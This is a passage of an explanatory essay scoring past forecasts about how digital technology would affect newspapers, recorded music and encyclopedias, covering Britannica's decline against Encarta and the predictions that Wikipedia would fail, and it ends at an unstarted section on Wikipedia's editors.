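# How well experts and incumbents forecast the effect of digital technology on newspapers, music and encyclopedias

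## How the three industries earned their money, and how to judge a forecast

Newspapers, record labels and encyclopedia publishers all sold information on paper, tape or disc. From about 1980, computers, and later the web, let people copy and deliver it at almost no cost. Publishers, label executives, stock analysts, technologists and scholars forecast how this would affect the three businesses, and the dates for many of those forecasts have now passed. Some forecasters expected print to vanish within a few years. Others expected the *incumbents*, the firms already established in a market when a new technology arrives, to carry their brands and customers into the new medium and prosper.

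Judging these forecasts requires some knowledge of how each industry earned its money, because the part of the product that customers valued was often not the part that made the money.

### What each industry sold before the web

A newspaper was a *bundle*, several products sold together so that the profitable ones paid for the others. It contained news, sport, recipes and two main kinds of advertising. Department stores, car dealers and national brands bought display advertisements, which were large and had pictures. Ordinary people and small firms bought classified advertisements, notices of a few lines offering a job, a flat or a used car.

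Advertising historically brought in about 80% of newspaper revenue, according to Kirchhoff (2011), *The U.S. Newspaper Industry in Transition*, a report for the research service of the US Congress. That money paid for foreign and investigative reporting and kept the price of a copy low. Varian (2010), *Newspaper economics*, a set of slides by a Google economist, breaks revenue down into 40% from local retailers, 32% from classified advertisers, 8% from national advertisers and 20% from readers. Printing and delivery took 52% of revenue and the newsroom 14%, so what readers paid did not cover even printing and delivery.

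Classified advertising had little prestige at newspapers. MinnPost's *How Craigslist killed newspapers' golden goose* (2014) contrasts the display salespeople, who had the expense accounts and bonuses, with the telemarketers in cubicles who sold the classifieds and kept the business going. Many people also subscribed just for the classifieds, a newspaper insider recalls in Riptide's *An oral history of the epic collision between journalism and digital technology*.

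The 80% share was fairly recent. Advertising made up 71% of combined advertising and circulation revenue in 1956 and 82% in 2000, based on the figures in Pew Research Center's *Estimated advertising and circulation revenue of the newspaper industry*. The Columbia Journalism Review attributes most of the rise to the closing of rival papers, which left advertisers in many cities with only one newspaper to advertise in. That explanation looks incomplete, since only 2% of cities still had competing dailies in 1971, according to Kirchhoff. The share in 2000 was close to its peak, so it would be a mistake to treat it as normal for the business.

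Record labels mainly sold albums. US shipments of recorded music came to $14.6 billion at list prices in 1999, according to the *2005 Year-End Statistics* of the RIAA, the American labels' trade association. Albums on CD, cassette and vinyl made up about 95% of that and singles about 2%. Shops and music clubs sold much of the stock below list price (Stereophile, *US Music Sales Hit New High in 1999*, 2000). A listener who wanted one song usually had to buy the whole album. Labels never released most album tracks as singles, and the singles they did release typically cost four or five dollars (Danaher, *Is iTunes Killing the Music Industry?*, 2009). This was partly policy, as the major labels moved buyers away from cheap singles during the late 1980s and the 1990s (Cashmere, 2026).

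Labels also bundled albums together, in the sense that hits paid for failures. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the American television series *Frontline* in 2004, Wiser reported the RIAA's estimate that only 10% of albums became profitable. An artist at a major label might need to sell more than a million copies before an album made a profit. High CD prices supported this arrangement, and competition between shops did not always set those prices. In 2000 the FTC, the American competition regulator, announced settlements with the five distributors that sold about 85% of the country's CDs. It had accused them of using advertising subsidies to stop shops from promoting discounts, costing buyers as much as $480 million over three years.

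Encyclopedia publishers depended on their sales forces. *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the most prestigious set in English, cost $1,500 to $2,200 depending on the binding. *Blown to Bits* (1999), a business book by the consultants Evans and Wurster, puts the salesperson's commission at $500 to $600 per set, at least twice the production cost of about $250. At its peak in 1989, the company had revenue of $650 million and 2,300 salespeople, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britannica Gives In and Gets Online* (1999).

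Those salespeople called at people's homes, and getting inside took skill. *Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Seventh Circuit, 1979) sets out findings that Britannica's salesmen had posed as advertising researchers and later thrown away their questionnaires unanalysed. *Encyclopædia Britannica, Inc. (A)* (Govindarajan and Kopallé, 2002) reprints from a 1968 textbook a sales script for another encyclopedia. The salesman asks who in the household would use the set most, and finds out about the children. He then shows list prices totalling $547 and offers everything for an average of "only $41.50" a year over ten years, under instructions not to say the word "dollars".

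Parents bought encyclopedias as much for reassurance as for reference. Evans and Wurster report that Britannica's own market research found that the typical owner opened the encyclopedia less than once a year. A forecaster who compared Britannica only with other encyclopedias would have asked whose articles were better, and could have missed that a worried parent might have been choosing between the books and a home computer at about the same price.

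### Replacement, lost income and survival

*Displacement* means that a new product or service takes over the users or the income of an older one. The older product can lose one without the other, and the firm can survive either loss. So a forecaster who predicts the end of newspapers might mean that people will stop reading them in print, that the money will disappear, or that the companies will close. The economist Gentzkow quotes a 2012 report from the University of Southern California's Annenberg School predicting that most major US dailies would be gone "as print editions" in about five years. That forecast is about the printed product, so it could come true even if the publishers kept their newsrooms and websites and stayed in business.

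Newspapers lost income much faster than they lost readers. *Trading Dollars for Dollars* (Gentzkow, 2013) estimated how long Americans spent with each medium and divided advertising revenue by those hours. Time spent reading printed papers had been falling since 1980, and the decline sped up only slightly after the web arrived, which accounted for a drop of only about 10%. Advertising revenue per hour of print reading fell from $2.78 in 2008 to $1.57 in 2012. Gentzkow inferred reading time from circulation and assumed that people spent as long with each copy as in 2008, so he would have understated the fall in reading time if subscribers had begun to skim. Still, a forecaster who watched only the number of readers would have had little warning of the fall in revenue.

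Print encyclopedia publishers lost customers and income together, and no successor earned the income they lost. CD-ROM encyclopedias listed at $50 to $70 and computer makers mostly gave them away, so sales of encyclopedias of all kinds shrank to a tenth of their former value, according to Evans and Wurster. Britannica survived, with about 350 employees in 1999. Many newspaper companies also survived on less income. *Greatly Exaggerated*, a book on the predicted death of newspapers, puts most profit margins at 10–15% after advertising plunged, where margins above 20% had once been routine.

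### Five checks on a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it has a *resolution criterion*: the measure, threshold and date that determine whether it was true or false. Kirchhoff cites a forecast that nearly has one. In 2008 Vin Crosbie, a professor and consultant, predicted that more than half of the roughly 1,400 American dailies could be out of business by the end of the next decade. The measure is the number of papers in business and the threshold is about 700. But it is unclear whether a paper that merges with its neighbour is out of business, and because Crosbie said "could", the forecast would not be strictly false if most papers survived. The date is also ambiguous. Counting from 2008, the next decade ended around 2019, but a reader of Kirchhoff's January 2011 report might reasonably take it to mean 2030.

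Once the criterion is clear, we can check whether the forecast was right about five things: direction, size, timing, cause and winner. In an invented example, an industry has sales of $10 billion a year, and an analyst writes that "sales will halve in ten years because of X", where X is a new device. Sales are $7 billion after ten years and fall to $5 billion in the fourteenth year.

| Check | What the scorer compares | Result in the invented case | Score |
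|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Whether sales rose or fell | They fell | Right |
| Size | The forecast and actual change after ten years | 50% forecast, 30% actual | Wrong by 20 percentage points |
| Timing | The forecast and actual year of halving | Year 10 forecast, year 14 actual | Four years too early |
| Cause | Sales in places with and without X | They fell nearly as fast in regions that never got X | Mostly wrong |
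| Winner | Who ended up with the customers or the money | The analyst named nobody | No score |

Direction is the easiest check, since a coin toss would get it right half the time. Size and timing overlap. Here, expecting too fast a decline makes the forecast wrong on both, and it would be unfair to count that one mistake twice. But if sales level off at $6.5 billion for good, the analyst was wrong about size, because sales will never fall to the predicted level.

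Adjusting for inflation can change whether a forecast looks right. Suppose an analyst predicted that an industry's revenue would halve in a decade, and it fell from $10 billion to $7 billion. Without an adjustment, revenue fell by 30% and the forecast was badly wrong. If prices in general rose by 3% a year, or about 34% over the decade, the $7 billion is worth about $5.2 billion in first-year money, and the forecast missed by only two percentage points. Strictly, revenue still did not halve, which is a good reason to record the size of an error as well as whether the forecast was right.

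The cause is the hardest part of a forecast to judge, because people go on disputing it after the outcome is known. Evans and Wurster thought that Britannica's executives had at first dismissed the CD-ROM as a toy. Greenstein (2017), in *The Reference Wars*, used new source material and concluded that managers had understood the threat, but that conflicts between the old book business and the new one held them back. Both accounts fit the collapse in sales, so a forecaster who had blamed complacency in advance would be right only if the first account is correct.

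Most forecasts of size rest on *extrapolation*, which means continuing a past trend by a fixed amount or at a fixed rate. The choice matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. If sales fall from $10 billion to $5 billion in ten years, they have lost an average of $0.5 billion a year, or about 6.7% a year. If they keep falling by the fixed amount, they reach zero in year 20, but if they keep falling at the fixed rate, they are still $2.5 billion in year 20 and never reach zero. Forecasters who name the year in which the last copy will be printed have usually assumed a fixed yearly amount.

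A forecaster can instead start from similar past cases, called the *reference class*, and ask how often an outcome occurred among them, which is the *base rate*. Gentzkow's history supplies two cases. Radio in the 1920s and 1930s, and television in the 1940s and 1950s, each captured over an hour of the average adult's day and roughly a fifth of the advertising market within a decade. Neither clearly lowered what older media earned per hour of attention. In 1995, the base rate for a new medium severely damaging newspaper advertising was therefore zero out of two, and a forecaster who relied on it would have been badly wrong. Two cases are very few, and neither radio nor television threatened classified advertising, because people couldn't search a broadcast for a two-bedroom flat. They could search the web, and by Gentzkow's figures classified revenue per hour of reading fell by about two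 thirds between 2005 and 2012.

### Why famous wrong predictions are a poor sample

People remember some predictions because they were wrong. An executive who dismissed a technology that later succeeded ends up in books and slide shows, while one who correctly dismissed a failure is forgotten. This *selection problem* can make forecasters look much less accurate than they were. Suppose executives make 200 forecasts and get 150 right. If later writers repeat 20 of the misses and 3 of the hits, their readers will see an error rate of 87%, when the true rate was 25%.

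Vague forecasts are hard to judge because a later writer can fit them to almost any outcome. Wiser notes that in 1987 record executives reportedly believed the price of a CD would eventually settle around $10, but they gave no date. In the early 1990s a price war among shops brought popular CDs down to $9.99, according to the FTC, and in 2004 Wiser found new ones at upwards of $16. Whether the executives were right depends on the year one checks. When Britannica put its encyclopedia online for free in 1999, a Bain consultant told the Los Angeles Times that the move would be "very, very tough" for the company. The same consultant also said that traditional businesses held the best assets and that in the next act "the empire strikes back", so any outcome would have fit at least one of the consultant's remarks.

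In 2008 Jeff Zucker, then head of NBC Universal, warned of "trading analog dollars for digital pennies", a line Gentzkow borrowed to describe the common view of news online. The phrase doesn't distinguish total revenue from revenue per hour of attention. Newspapers did earn far less in total from their websites than from print, but Gentzkow found that they earned more per hour of attention online, $3.79 against $2.78 for print in 2008. Their total online revenue was low because people spent less than a tenth as much time on the sites as with the printed paper.

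For these reasons, a forecast with a number and a date is better evidence of how well people forecast than a quotable remark, even one that turned out to be right. That doesn't make the forecast more likely to come true. The best evidence is a whole set of forecasts collected before the outcomes were known, which is the aim of the later studies of forecast accuracy.

Motive also matters when judging a forecast. Research firms sell forecasts, consultants sell advice to companies that a forecast has alarmed, and others want to provoke. The Wall Street analyst Craig Moffett wrote in 2008 that it was "idiotic on its face" to think online advertising might pay for real news-gathering, and Gentzkow lists three publications from 2009 that repeated the line. A more careful sentence would probably have been repeated less. Incumbents have reason to play down the threat, because a publisher that forecasts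 its own collapse frightens lenders and staff. A motive does not show that a forecast was wrong, so Moffett's claim still has to be tested against newspapers' financial accounts.

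## Britannica, Encarta and the CD-ROM encyclopedia

Of the three industries, encyclopedias collapsed first. Britannica's sales peaked at about $650 million in 1989 or 1990, depending on the account. In 1996 its owner, a charitable foundation, sold the company for less than half its book value, the net worth in its accounts. The CD-ROM, a compact disc that a computer reads, is usually blamed. Forecasters had begun predicting the future of electronic encyclopedias a decade earlier, so their predictions can be checked against a complete rise and fall.

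### From record sales to a forced sale

Britannica went electronic early but withheld the electronic version of its main encyclopedia from most people. In 1981 it let business customers search the encyclopedia through Lexis-Nexis, an online information service, but refused schools, libraries and individuals the same access, according to Govindarajan and Kopallé. Its first CD-ROM held *Compton's*, a children's encyclopedia that it used to give to families who bought the main set. The disc took three years and $8.5 million to make, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Click-to-navigate is the key to CD-ROM* (1994). It came out in 1989 with pictures and sound, priced at $750 for schools and libraries, and had sold nearly 3 million copies by April 1994.

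Microsoft also wanted an encyclopedia, but Britannica and World Book refused to license their text, so it settled for *Funk & Wagnalls*, a cheap set sold in supermarkets, and released the result as Encarta in 1993. According to The Rumpus' *The Story of Encarta*, a summary of a 2009 New York Times article, Encarta started at $395, the going rate for such discs. Compton's immediately undercut it, Microsoft undercut Compton's, and Encarta became the world's best-selling CD-ROM encyclopedia at $99.

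Britannica sold 51,000 printed sets in 1994, less than half as many as four years earlier, according to Smith (2017) in *Who Killed The Encyclopedia?* That July it began selling the main encyclopedia on a single disc for $995. The disc's price had fallen to $200 by 1996 and $59.95 by October 2001, according to a teaching case by Backus and Cabral. Microsoft was then charging $74.95 for its Encarta reference disc, and the printed Britannica set still cost $1,295.

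The foundation had put the company up for sale in May 1995. Bankers spent nearly eighteen months looking for a buyer, and Microsoft was among those who declined, according to a book chapter reprinted in Capitalism Magazine as *How Encyclopedia Britannica Was Blown To Bits* (2000). The financier Jacob Safra eventually bought the company and ended its home sales programme. In 1999 the company tried giving the encyclopedia away online and relying on advertising for revenue, an approach East describes as unsustainable in *The Rolls Royce of the Library Reference Collection*. By 2003 it was selling schools an edition without advertisements (Education Week's *Ed-Tech Policy* (2003)). In 2012 it announced that it would stop printing the encyclopedia, three years after Microsoft closed Encarta, which Wikipedia had by then far outgrown.

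Britannica is now a profitable software and website business. It filed confidentially for a US share offering in January 2024 (BusinessLIVE, 2024). A year later its chief executive, Jorge Cauz, put its pro forma profit margin at about 45%, according to The Star's *Britannica’s bold 21st century rewrite* (2025). The company was selling educational software to schools and libraries, along with AI agent software for uses such as customer service chatbots, and was considering a valuation of about $1 billion. It is presumably still much smaller than in 1990, when its sales were $650 million. At a 45% margin, those sales would yield over $290 million a year, and few owners would sell shares at three or four times profit.

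### What buyers were paying for

In *The Crisis at Encyclopædia Britannica*, Greenstein and Devereux (2017) repeat the company's finding that owners rarely opened the books. The historian Yoni Appelbaum concluded from their study that Britannica sold "$250 worth of books for $1500" to middle-class parents who wanted an edge for their children (reposted in Little Green Footballs' *Wikipedia Didn’t Kill Britannica. Windows Did*).

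Bruce Miller, a librarian at the University of California, San Diego, told the San Diego Reader in 1995 that he had never used the printed *Britannica* in his work at the university. He started consulting it when he could do so from his desk. The interview appears in *Encyclopedia Britannica tries to catch up in La Jolla*, a long article for which several Britannica managers also discussed their plans.

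If owners hardly read Britannica, the quality of its articles could not protect it, and Encarta, based on a set sold in supermarkets, was good enough. Evans and Wurster go further, arguing that the main competitor was the home computer, which relieved the same parental guilt as an encyclopedia, and that Encarta was only a minor extra.

That last claim is hard to settle, but the dates give it some support. Encarta only went on sale in 1993, and Britannica was already short of money that year, when it sold the Compton's business to the Tribune Company for $57 million, so some of the fall in print sales must have come before Encarta could have done much harm. Greenstein, however, blames competition from Encarta for the sharp declines. Comparing annual sales with the spread of home computers would help to separate the two causes. Rare use doesn't prove that guilt drove people to buy encyclopedias,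 since people also value things they seldom need, such as a first-aid kit.

### Did Britannica's managers see the threat?

In the familiar story, Britannica's executives did not see the threat from the CD-ROM because they took it for a toy. Evans and Wurster call that view reasonable, given where Encarta's text came from, but they had no statement from an executive expressing it. They inferred the executives' view "from their inaction", so their account depends on Britannica having done very little.

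By 1995 most of Britannica's articles had been in electronic form for about twenty years, according to the San Diego Reader. In 1988 the company hired a small Californian software firm, the Del Mar Group, to build an electronic index to the main set, and in 1990 it bought the firm. Early in 1992 Del Mar's engineers sent head office a paper arguing that customers would soon look things up over a network. Britannica Online went on sale to universities in the autumn of 1994, when most companies had no website. This record fits Greenstein's argument that Britannica's managers neither misread the threat nor lacked technical skill.

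The Compton's disc is weak evidence that Britannica took CD-ROMs seriously. Britannica was already giving the printed *Compton's* away, so a disc version did not endanger its main product, and a company that considered CD-ROMs toys might well have started with its children's encyclopedia. The pricing of the main disc is better evidence. Evans and Wurster report that buyers of the books got it free, while anyone who wanted only the disc had to pay about $1,000, which suggests that managers feared it would take sales from the books. But this policy dates from 1994, and even in the familiar story executives had recognised the danger by then.

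Joseph Esposito, who ran Britannica in the mid-1990s, conceded to the San Diego Reader that until a certain point "a lot of decisions were being made to defer to the direct-sales force". The admission was convenient for him, because most of those decisions were made by managers who left before he took charge. But Robert McHenry, the editor in chief, also blamed the influence of the sales staff, according to Wikipedia's *Robert McHenry*. His account falls between the two explanations, since he says senior managers were reluctant to embrace the technology because of the people who sold the books.

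Greenstein calls the underlying problem *organisational diseconomies of scope*, which means that one firm runs two lines of business worse than two separate firms would. Britannica's costs show how this could happen. The cheapest set sold for $1,500. After $250 for production and up to $600 for commission, at least $650 remained for editors and other costs. A $99 disc cost about $1.50 to press, so the company would have had to sell nearly seven discs to replace that $650, and more once shops had taken their share. The disc's price also could not cover a $500 commission, so managers who promoted it were threatening the income of the colleagues whose sales funded it.

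Evans and Wurster tell much of this story too, including a revolt by the sales force, so they disagree with Greenstein only about whether managers understood the threat before sales fell. Greenstein has the better evidence on that point, because the managers did act.

A technical problem also briefly delayed the disc. The text took up about 130 million bytes and the index and other software another 810 million, but a disc held roughly 650 million. Britannica released a clumsy two-disc version for corporate users in 1993. Esposito approved a single consumer disc at the end of that year. The engineers dropped some rarely used search functions to make it fit, and the disc was on sale by the following July.

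Esposito later gave another explanation, saying in Tedium (2017) that Britannica had turned Microsoft down twice, the second time because it had already decided that CD-ROMs were the wrong business and that regular updating over the internet was the right one. But in 1995 he had told the San Diego Reader that the disc was the sales force's "favorite thing" and a growing share of sales, which doesn't suggest that the company was abandoning it. His view that CD-ROMs were a bad business has better support, since Tom Panelas of Britannica told Book Business that selling CDs through shops left publishers with low margins and little control.

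Better management might not have saved much of Britannica's revenue. Compton's was the largest multimedia publisher in 1993, with 18% of the market and revenue of a little over $60 million, including programs it distributed for other publishers. That implies a total market of roughly $330 million, about half of Britannica's sales in 1990. Conflict with the sales force helps to explain why Britannica moved slowly, but the company would have become far smaller even if it had moved faster.

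### Scoring the forecasts

Ken Kister, a reference librarian and an authority on encyclopedias, wrote in 1986 that computers would not replace encyclopedias "anytime soon". But in the same passage, which East quotes, he also expected electronic encyclopedias to compete on a roughly equal footing with print by the end of the century, as computer terminals spread through homes, schools and libraries.

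Kister's forecast gave a date but was vague about the measure. Discs were far ahead of print in copies sold by April 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the two were closer in revenue. At about $1,500 each, Britannica's 51,000 sets would have brought in some $77 million in 1994, a little more than the whole Compton's business had earned the year before. Kister was right about the direction of the change, but on either measure parity arrived about six years before the forecast date, and by 2000 print had fallen well behind.

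Microsoft overestimated how much it could charge for an encyclopedia on disc. In 1985 Bill Gates envisioned a "high-price, high-demand" disc that might become as profitable as Word or Excel, and the company thought it could charge $1,000 to $2,000, according to The Rumpus. The eventual price was $99, or 5% to 10% of that. For several years, though, the forecast would have seemed only moderately high. Compton's cost $750 in 1989, and its Windows version still cost $695 in December 1992, according to *Compton's MultiMedia Encyclopedia, Windows Edition* (Mann, 1992). Competition then drove prices down. Microsoft contributed by giving Encarta away with many new computers, as Information Today reports, and won the market partly because of these lower prices.

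Britannica's managers also expected to keep charging a high price. Esposito argued in 1995 that *Britannica* did not really compete with Encarta, and that at Encarta's price there would not be enough American households to pay for *Britannica*'s development. Jack Dailey of World Book similarly called his product "the Cadillac of encyclopedias" and refused to sell it like a Yugo, a notoriously cheap car. In 2001, the *Britannica* disc cost less than Encarta's.

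Esposito's forecast about the internet was much better. He predicted that Britannica Online would become "the core Britannica encyclopedia" over time, and it did, although the customers were not quite the ones he had in mind. Esposito called Britannica a consumer products company, and the San Diego Reader thought it unlikely to reach its 250th birthday unless home users embraced the online version. But by the time the company history *Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc* was written, after Safra's purchase, the company relied largely on CD-ROMs and educational subscribers. Britannica turned 250 in 2018 (Hautzinger, *250 Years of the Encyclopaedia Britannica*).

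| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Cause | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kister, 1986: electronic and print roughly equal by 2000 | Right | Too small, since print fell far behind | About six years too late | Partly right: computers spread, but free discs also mattered | Named nobody |
| Microsoft, 1985: a disc at $1,000 to $2,000 with high demand | Right about demand | Price 10 to 20 times too high | No date | None given | Right about copies sold, wrong about profit |
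| Esposito, 1995: *Britannica* can keep a premium price on disc | Wrong | Price fell 94% by 2001 | No date | Wrong: cheaper discs did compete | Named nobody |
| Esposito, 1995: the online version becomes the core product | Right | No figure | No date; print ended 17 years later | Mostly right: easier updating and delivery | Britannica survived, but schools mattered more than he expected |

Some other statements are too vague to score. The Christian Science Monitor's *In the future, a computer may replace your bookshelf* appeared in December 1985, but its headline gives no date and makes no firm prediction. Tom Corddry, who ran Microsoft's multimedia projects in the 1990s, later said that his team knew from the beginning that they were "a temporary business" which the internet would overtake. That would be an impressive forecast if someone had written it down at the time, but it is hard to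 reconcile with Microsoft's hopes in 1985 and with Esposito's memory that Microsoft doubted the internet's long-term potential.

Esposito also predicted that more than a million college students would be using Britannica Online by the end of 1995. The prediction has a number and a date, but "using" is ambiguous. Universities paid according to enrollment, so a million students could have access without a million ever looking something up. Britannica had good reason to know the difference, since buyers had left volumes of its printed encyclopedia unopened for decades.

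## Wikipedia and the forecasts that it would fail

When Microsoft closed Encarta in 2009, Wikipedia was eight years old and had nearly three million articles in English. People had been predicting its failure for most of its life. Joseph Reagle, a communication scholar who has followed the site since 2004, sorts these predictions into four periods in *The many (reported) deaths of Wikipedia* (2020). At first people doubted that the site would grow, and then they argued about whether it was an encyclopedia at all. From 2005 they doubted that a site open to vandals could last, and from 2009 that enough volunteers would stay to maintain it.

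Reagle gathered gloomy predictions about a site that survived, so the collection shows how each forecaster reasoned but not how often such reasoning fails.

### A thousand articles a month

Wikipedia began as a side project of Nupedia, a free online encyclopedia that experts would write and review. Jimmy Wales, who ran a web portal called Bomis, had hired Larry Sanger, a new philosophy PhD, to build Nupedia. By the end of 2000 it had two finished articles. In January 2001 Wales and Sanger opened a wiki, a website whose visitors can edit its pages, hoping it would produce drafts for Nupedia. Wales feared that the result would be "complete rubbish".

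That July, when the site had about 6,000 articles, Sanger calculated that it would have 84,000 in seven years if it kept producing 1,000 a month, which he thought "perfectly possible", according to the passage reproduced by Quotewise. The table compares this linear extrapolation with the counts Wikipedia publishes for its English edition, and with a second extrapolation in which the number of articles doubles every year from January 2003.

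| 1 January | Actual articles | 1,000 a month since launch | Doubling yearly from 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 19,700 | 12,000 | |
| 2003 | 96,500 | 24,000 | 96,500 |
| 2004 | 188,800 | 36,000 | 193,000 |
| 2005 | 438,500 | 48,000 | 386,000 |
| 2006 | 895,000 | 60,000 | 772,000 |
| 2007 | 1,560,000 | 72,000 | 1,544,000 |
| 2008 | 2,153,000 | 84,000 | 3,088,000 |
| 2009 | 2,679,000 | 96,000 | 6,176,000 |

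English Wikipedia passed 84,000 articles before the end of 2002 and two million in September 2007. By January 2008, it had about 26 times as many articles as the 84,000 Sanger had projected for that date.

A forecast that assumes a fixed number of new articles a month fails here because existing articles brought in new writers. Each time Google indexed the site, more people found its pages through searches, and some of them wrote new ones. The number of new articles therefore grew with the number already there. Suppose a site has N articles and adds another N in its first year. If it goes on adding N a year, it has 8N after seven years. If it doubles every year, it has 128N, which is 16 times as many. Both curves reach 2N at the end of the first year and stay close before then, so a forecaster with only six months of data could hardly tell them apart. Sanger had a hint of the faster growth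 soon afterwards, since the site had 13,000 articles by early October and was adding more than 2,000 a month.

Assuming that Wikipedia would keep doubling gave accurate forecasts for four years and then ones that were far too high. In April 2006 the Australian economist John Quiggin noted, in *wikipedia doubling time*, that extrapolation gave a billion articles in 2016. The real number was around five million. Quiggin didn't expect the extrapolation to hold, because exponential curves eventually flatten, and he said the real problem was to work out what would limit the growth. Academic researchers had been less careful. *The singularity is not near* (Suh, Convertino and colleagues, 2009) reported that much earlier work had treated Wikipedia's growth as fundamentally exponential, and found that growth had already slowed.

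Forecasters could also overestimate how much Wikipedia's growth would slow. Stolfi (2009), in *A Two-Phase Model for Wikipedia Growth*, fitted a curve on which the rate of new articles halves every four and a half years, so the total never exceeds about 5.9 million. English Wikipedia had that many in January 2020 and has about 7.3 million now. On Stolfi's curve, new articles would have fallen from about 1,800 a day in 2006 to about 110 by 2024, but the actual figure is around 500, according to Wikipedia.

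### Comparing volunteers with companies

In the spring of 2002 Peter Jacso, a computer science professor who reviewed reference products for information professionals, likened Wikipedia to a prank. He called its goal of 100,000 articles a "tall order" because that was twice the size of the *Columbia Encyclopedia*. Wikipedia reached 100,000 articles early in 2003.

Jacso's reasoning was sensible. He later told Reagle that many similar projects had failed, and that he had not expected a free service to succeed where Microsoft had failed with a subscription version of Encarta. Britannica had also tried and failed to support itself through advertising. A forecaster in 2002 who looked at the record of online encyclopedias would have found that almost none had succeeded.

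But the companies in this reference class had failed because they could not earn enough online to pay for their product, and Wikipedia had no writers to pay. Nupedia was a closer comparison, but its trouble was its long expert review, which Wikipedia left out. Jacso also had better evidence than any reference class, because Wikipedia had produced 19,700 articles in its first year. At that pace it would have reached 100,000 in about five years, so even the linear extrapolation that misled Sanger would have been enough to correct Jacso's forecast.

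Sanger shared some of Jacso's assumptions about money. In February 2002, just after Bomis had stopped paying him, he was arguing with Spanish volunteers who had left to start their own encyclopedia, partly over talk of advertising. In a message reprinted in *on the subject of wikipedia* (2005), he called it "frankly, silly" to think a project of this size could be properly managed without paid employees. He also thought that with proper guidance it might become the greatest encyclopedia in history within ten or twenty years. Sanger soon left, and the English edition grew almost tenfold over 2002 and 2003. He was partly right, though, because the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit Wales set up in 2003 to run the site, later hired a large staff.

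### An argument about a word

The predictions of Reagle's second period are nearly impossible to score because they depend on what counts as an encyclopedia. In January 2001 Wales asked Ward Cunningham, who invented the wiki, whether one could produce a useful encyclopedia. Cunningham said yes, but that in the end it would be a wiki and not an encyclopedia. By 2004 he had changed his mind, saying that "Wikipedia defines encyclopedia now". The media scholar danah boyd wrote in 2005 that Wikipedia "will never be an encyclopedia", because it lacked the necessary research and precision. Clay Shirky, another media scholar, replied that it would be one as soon as people widened the meaning of the word.

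Most people now use the word "encyclopedia" as Shirky expected, but boyd still held to the original view in 2019. Counting articles or errors could not settle the disagreement, which is about what an encyclopedia has to be.

In 2006 Sanger put boyd's view into practice by starting Citizendium, a rival to Wikipedia in which contributors were supposed to defer to experts. A year later, in *The Citizendium one year on*, he reported that article creation had doubled in 100 days, from 7 a day to 14, and that the rate was "almost certain to continue growing". Citizendium never came close to Wikipedia's rate, which was about 1,600 articles a day that year. To match it, Citizendium would have had to keep doubling its own rate every 100 days for almost two more years.

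### Goldman's five-year forecast

In December 2005 Eric Goldman, an American law professor, published *Wikipedia Will Fail Within 5 Years*. That year, a Wikipedia article had falsely linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and white nationalists had organised on other sites to save an article they favoured from deletion.

Goldman was more worried about marketers. As Wikipedia's traffic grew, a link from one of its articles became more valuable, both for the visitors it sent and because Google ranked a page higher when important sites linked to it. Anyone could add such a link, and Goldman expected marketers to do so by hand at first and then write scripts to do it in bulk. Volunteers would delete the spam for a while but eventually tire of it. Wikipedia would then have to restrict who could edit, he argued, or the spam would accumulate, the site would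 lose credibility, and the volunteers would have even less reason to clean it up.

A year later, in *Wikipedia Will Fail in Four Years*, Goldman added that Wikipedia would struggle to replace volunteers who burned out, because it offered them neither money nor public credit. At Epinions, a consumer review site where Goldman had worked, contributors got both, yet he suspected that most of the heaviest users from 1999 had left. Each departure from Wikipedia would increase the work for everyone else and drive out more people, in what he called a "death spiral".

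Goldman's comparisons were better than Jacso's because they were volunteer projects, like Wikipedia. He named Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, and the Open Directory Project, a catalogue of websites compiled by volunteers. Marketers and people gaming the system had overrun both. But he had very few comparisons, and in 2006 he admitted that he was relying only on the Open Directory.

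Goldman had first made the prediction over dinner with the lawyer Mike Godwin. Godwin disagreed, because Wikipedia had so far been remarkably resilient to attack and he thought its design let volunteers change their rules as new problems came up. Wikipedia made such a change almost at once, introducing *semi-protection*, which stopped new accounts from editing pages that vandals often targeted. Godwin and Goldman made a bet, with no money on it, to be judged on 2 December 2010.

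The forecasts gave a date but only a loose measure of failure. Goldman had predicted that Wikipedia would either lose its credibility or stop being open, and he counted each small restriction as a step towards closure. Every large website adds some restrictions, so on a loose reading his prediction was almost certain to come true. By 2009 he had narrowed the question. In *Wikipedia's Labor Squeeze and Its Consequences, Part 1*, he asked whether Wikipedia could let almost anyone edit and still be credible. He rejected popularity as a test because search engines would keep sending readers to the site for some time after its quality had declined.

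In his 2009 blog post *Failure and the Vision*, Reagle complained that an easy way to get attention is to make a provocative claim and then walk it back. He was responding to a news story with a headline that Wikipedia would still "fail within 5 years", which would have moved the deadline from 2010 to 2014. By 2020 he was much kinder, and praised Goldman for giving a date and a plausible theory when others had offered only a headline.

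Goldman conceded his error in *My 2005 Prediction of Wikipedia's Failure By 2010 Was Wrong* (2011). He thought the biggest change was that in 2007 Wikipedia went back to using *nofollow*, a tag that tells search engines to ignore a link. Spammers could still get a few clicks, but their links no longer improved their Google ranking, which removed most of the reward. Volunteers had also built better tools, so each of them could deal with more spam. In 2019 he told Reagle that he had not anticipated how well nofollow would work or how much the foundation's staff would grow. He also said he didn't know what Wikipedia would look like without its 100 or more full-time employees.

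Nofollow already existed when Goldman made his forecast, as Google had introduced it almost a year earlier, in January 2005. He assumed that spam would become more profitable as traffic grew, and overlooked that Wikipedia could remove most of the profit by changing one setting. Forecasters who predict a spiral often make this mistake. They work out how attackers will respond at each stage, but assume that defenders will keep using the same methods until they lose patience.

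Goldman was closer to right about restrictions, though still too early. He wrote that he would have called himself mostly correct if the English edition had widely adopted Flagged Revisions, a system that holds edits by untrusted users until a trusted editor approves them. Some other language editions had done so, but the English one used it only on problem pages.

A fair test of Goldman's method would apply it to many volunteer sites as they looked in 2005. It would have given the right forecast for the Open Directory, which by his account was effectively worthless a year later. It might also have worked for newer rivals such as Google's Knol and AOL's Owl. Between 2008 and 2010 journalists asked whether these would be "Wikipedia killers", and both are now defunct. Forecasting failure for every such site would probably have produced a good record, with Wikipedia as the one conspicuous error.

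### The missing editors

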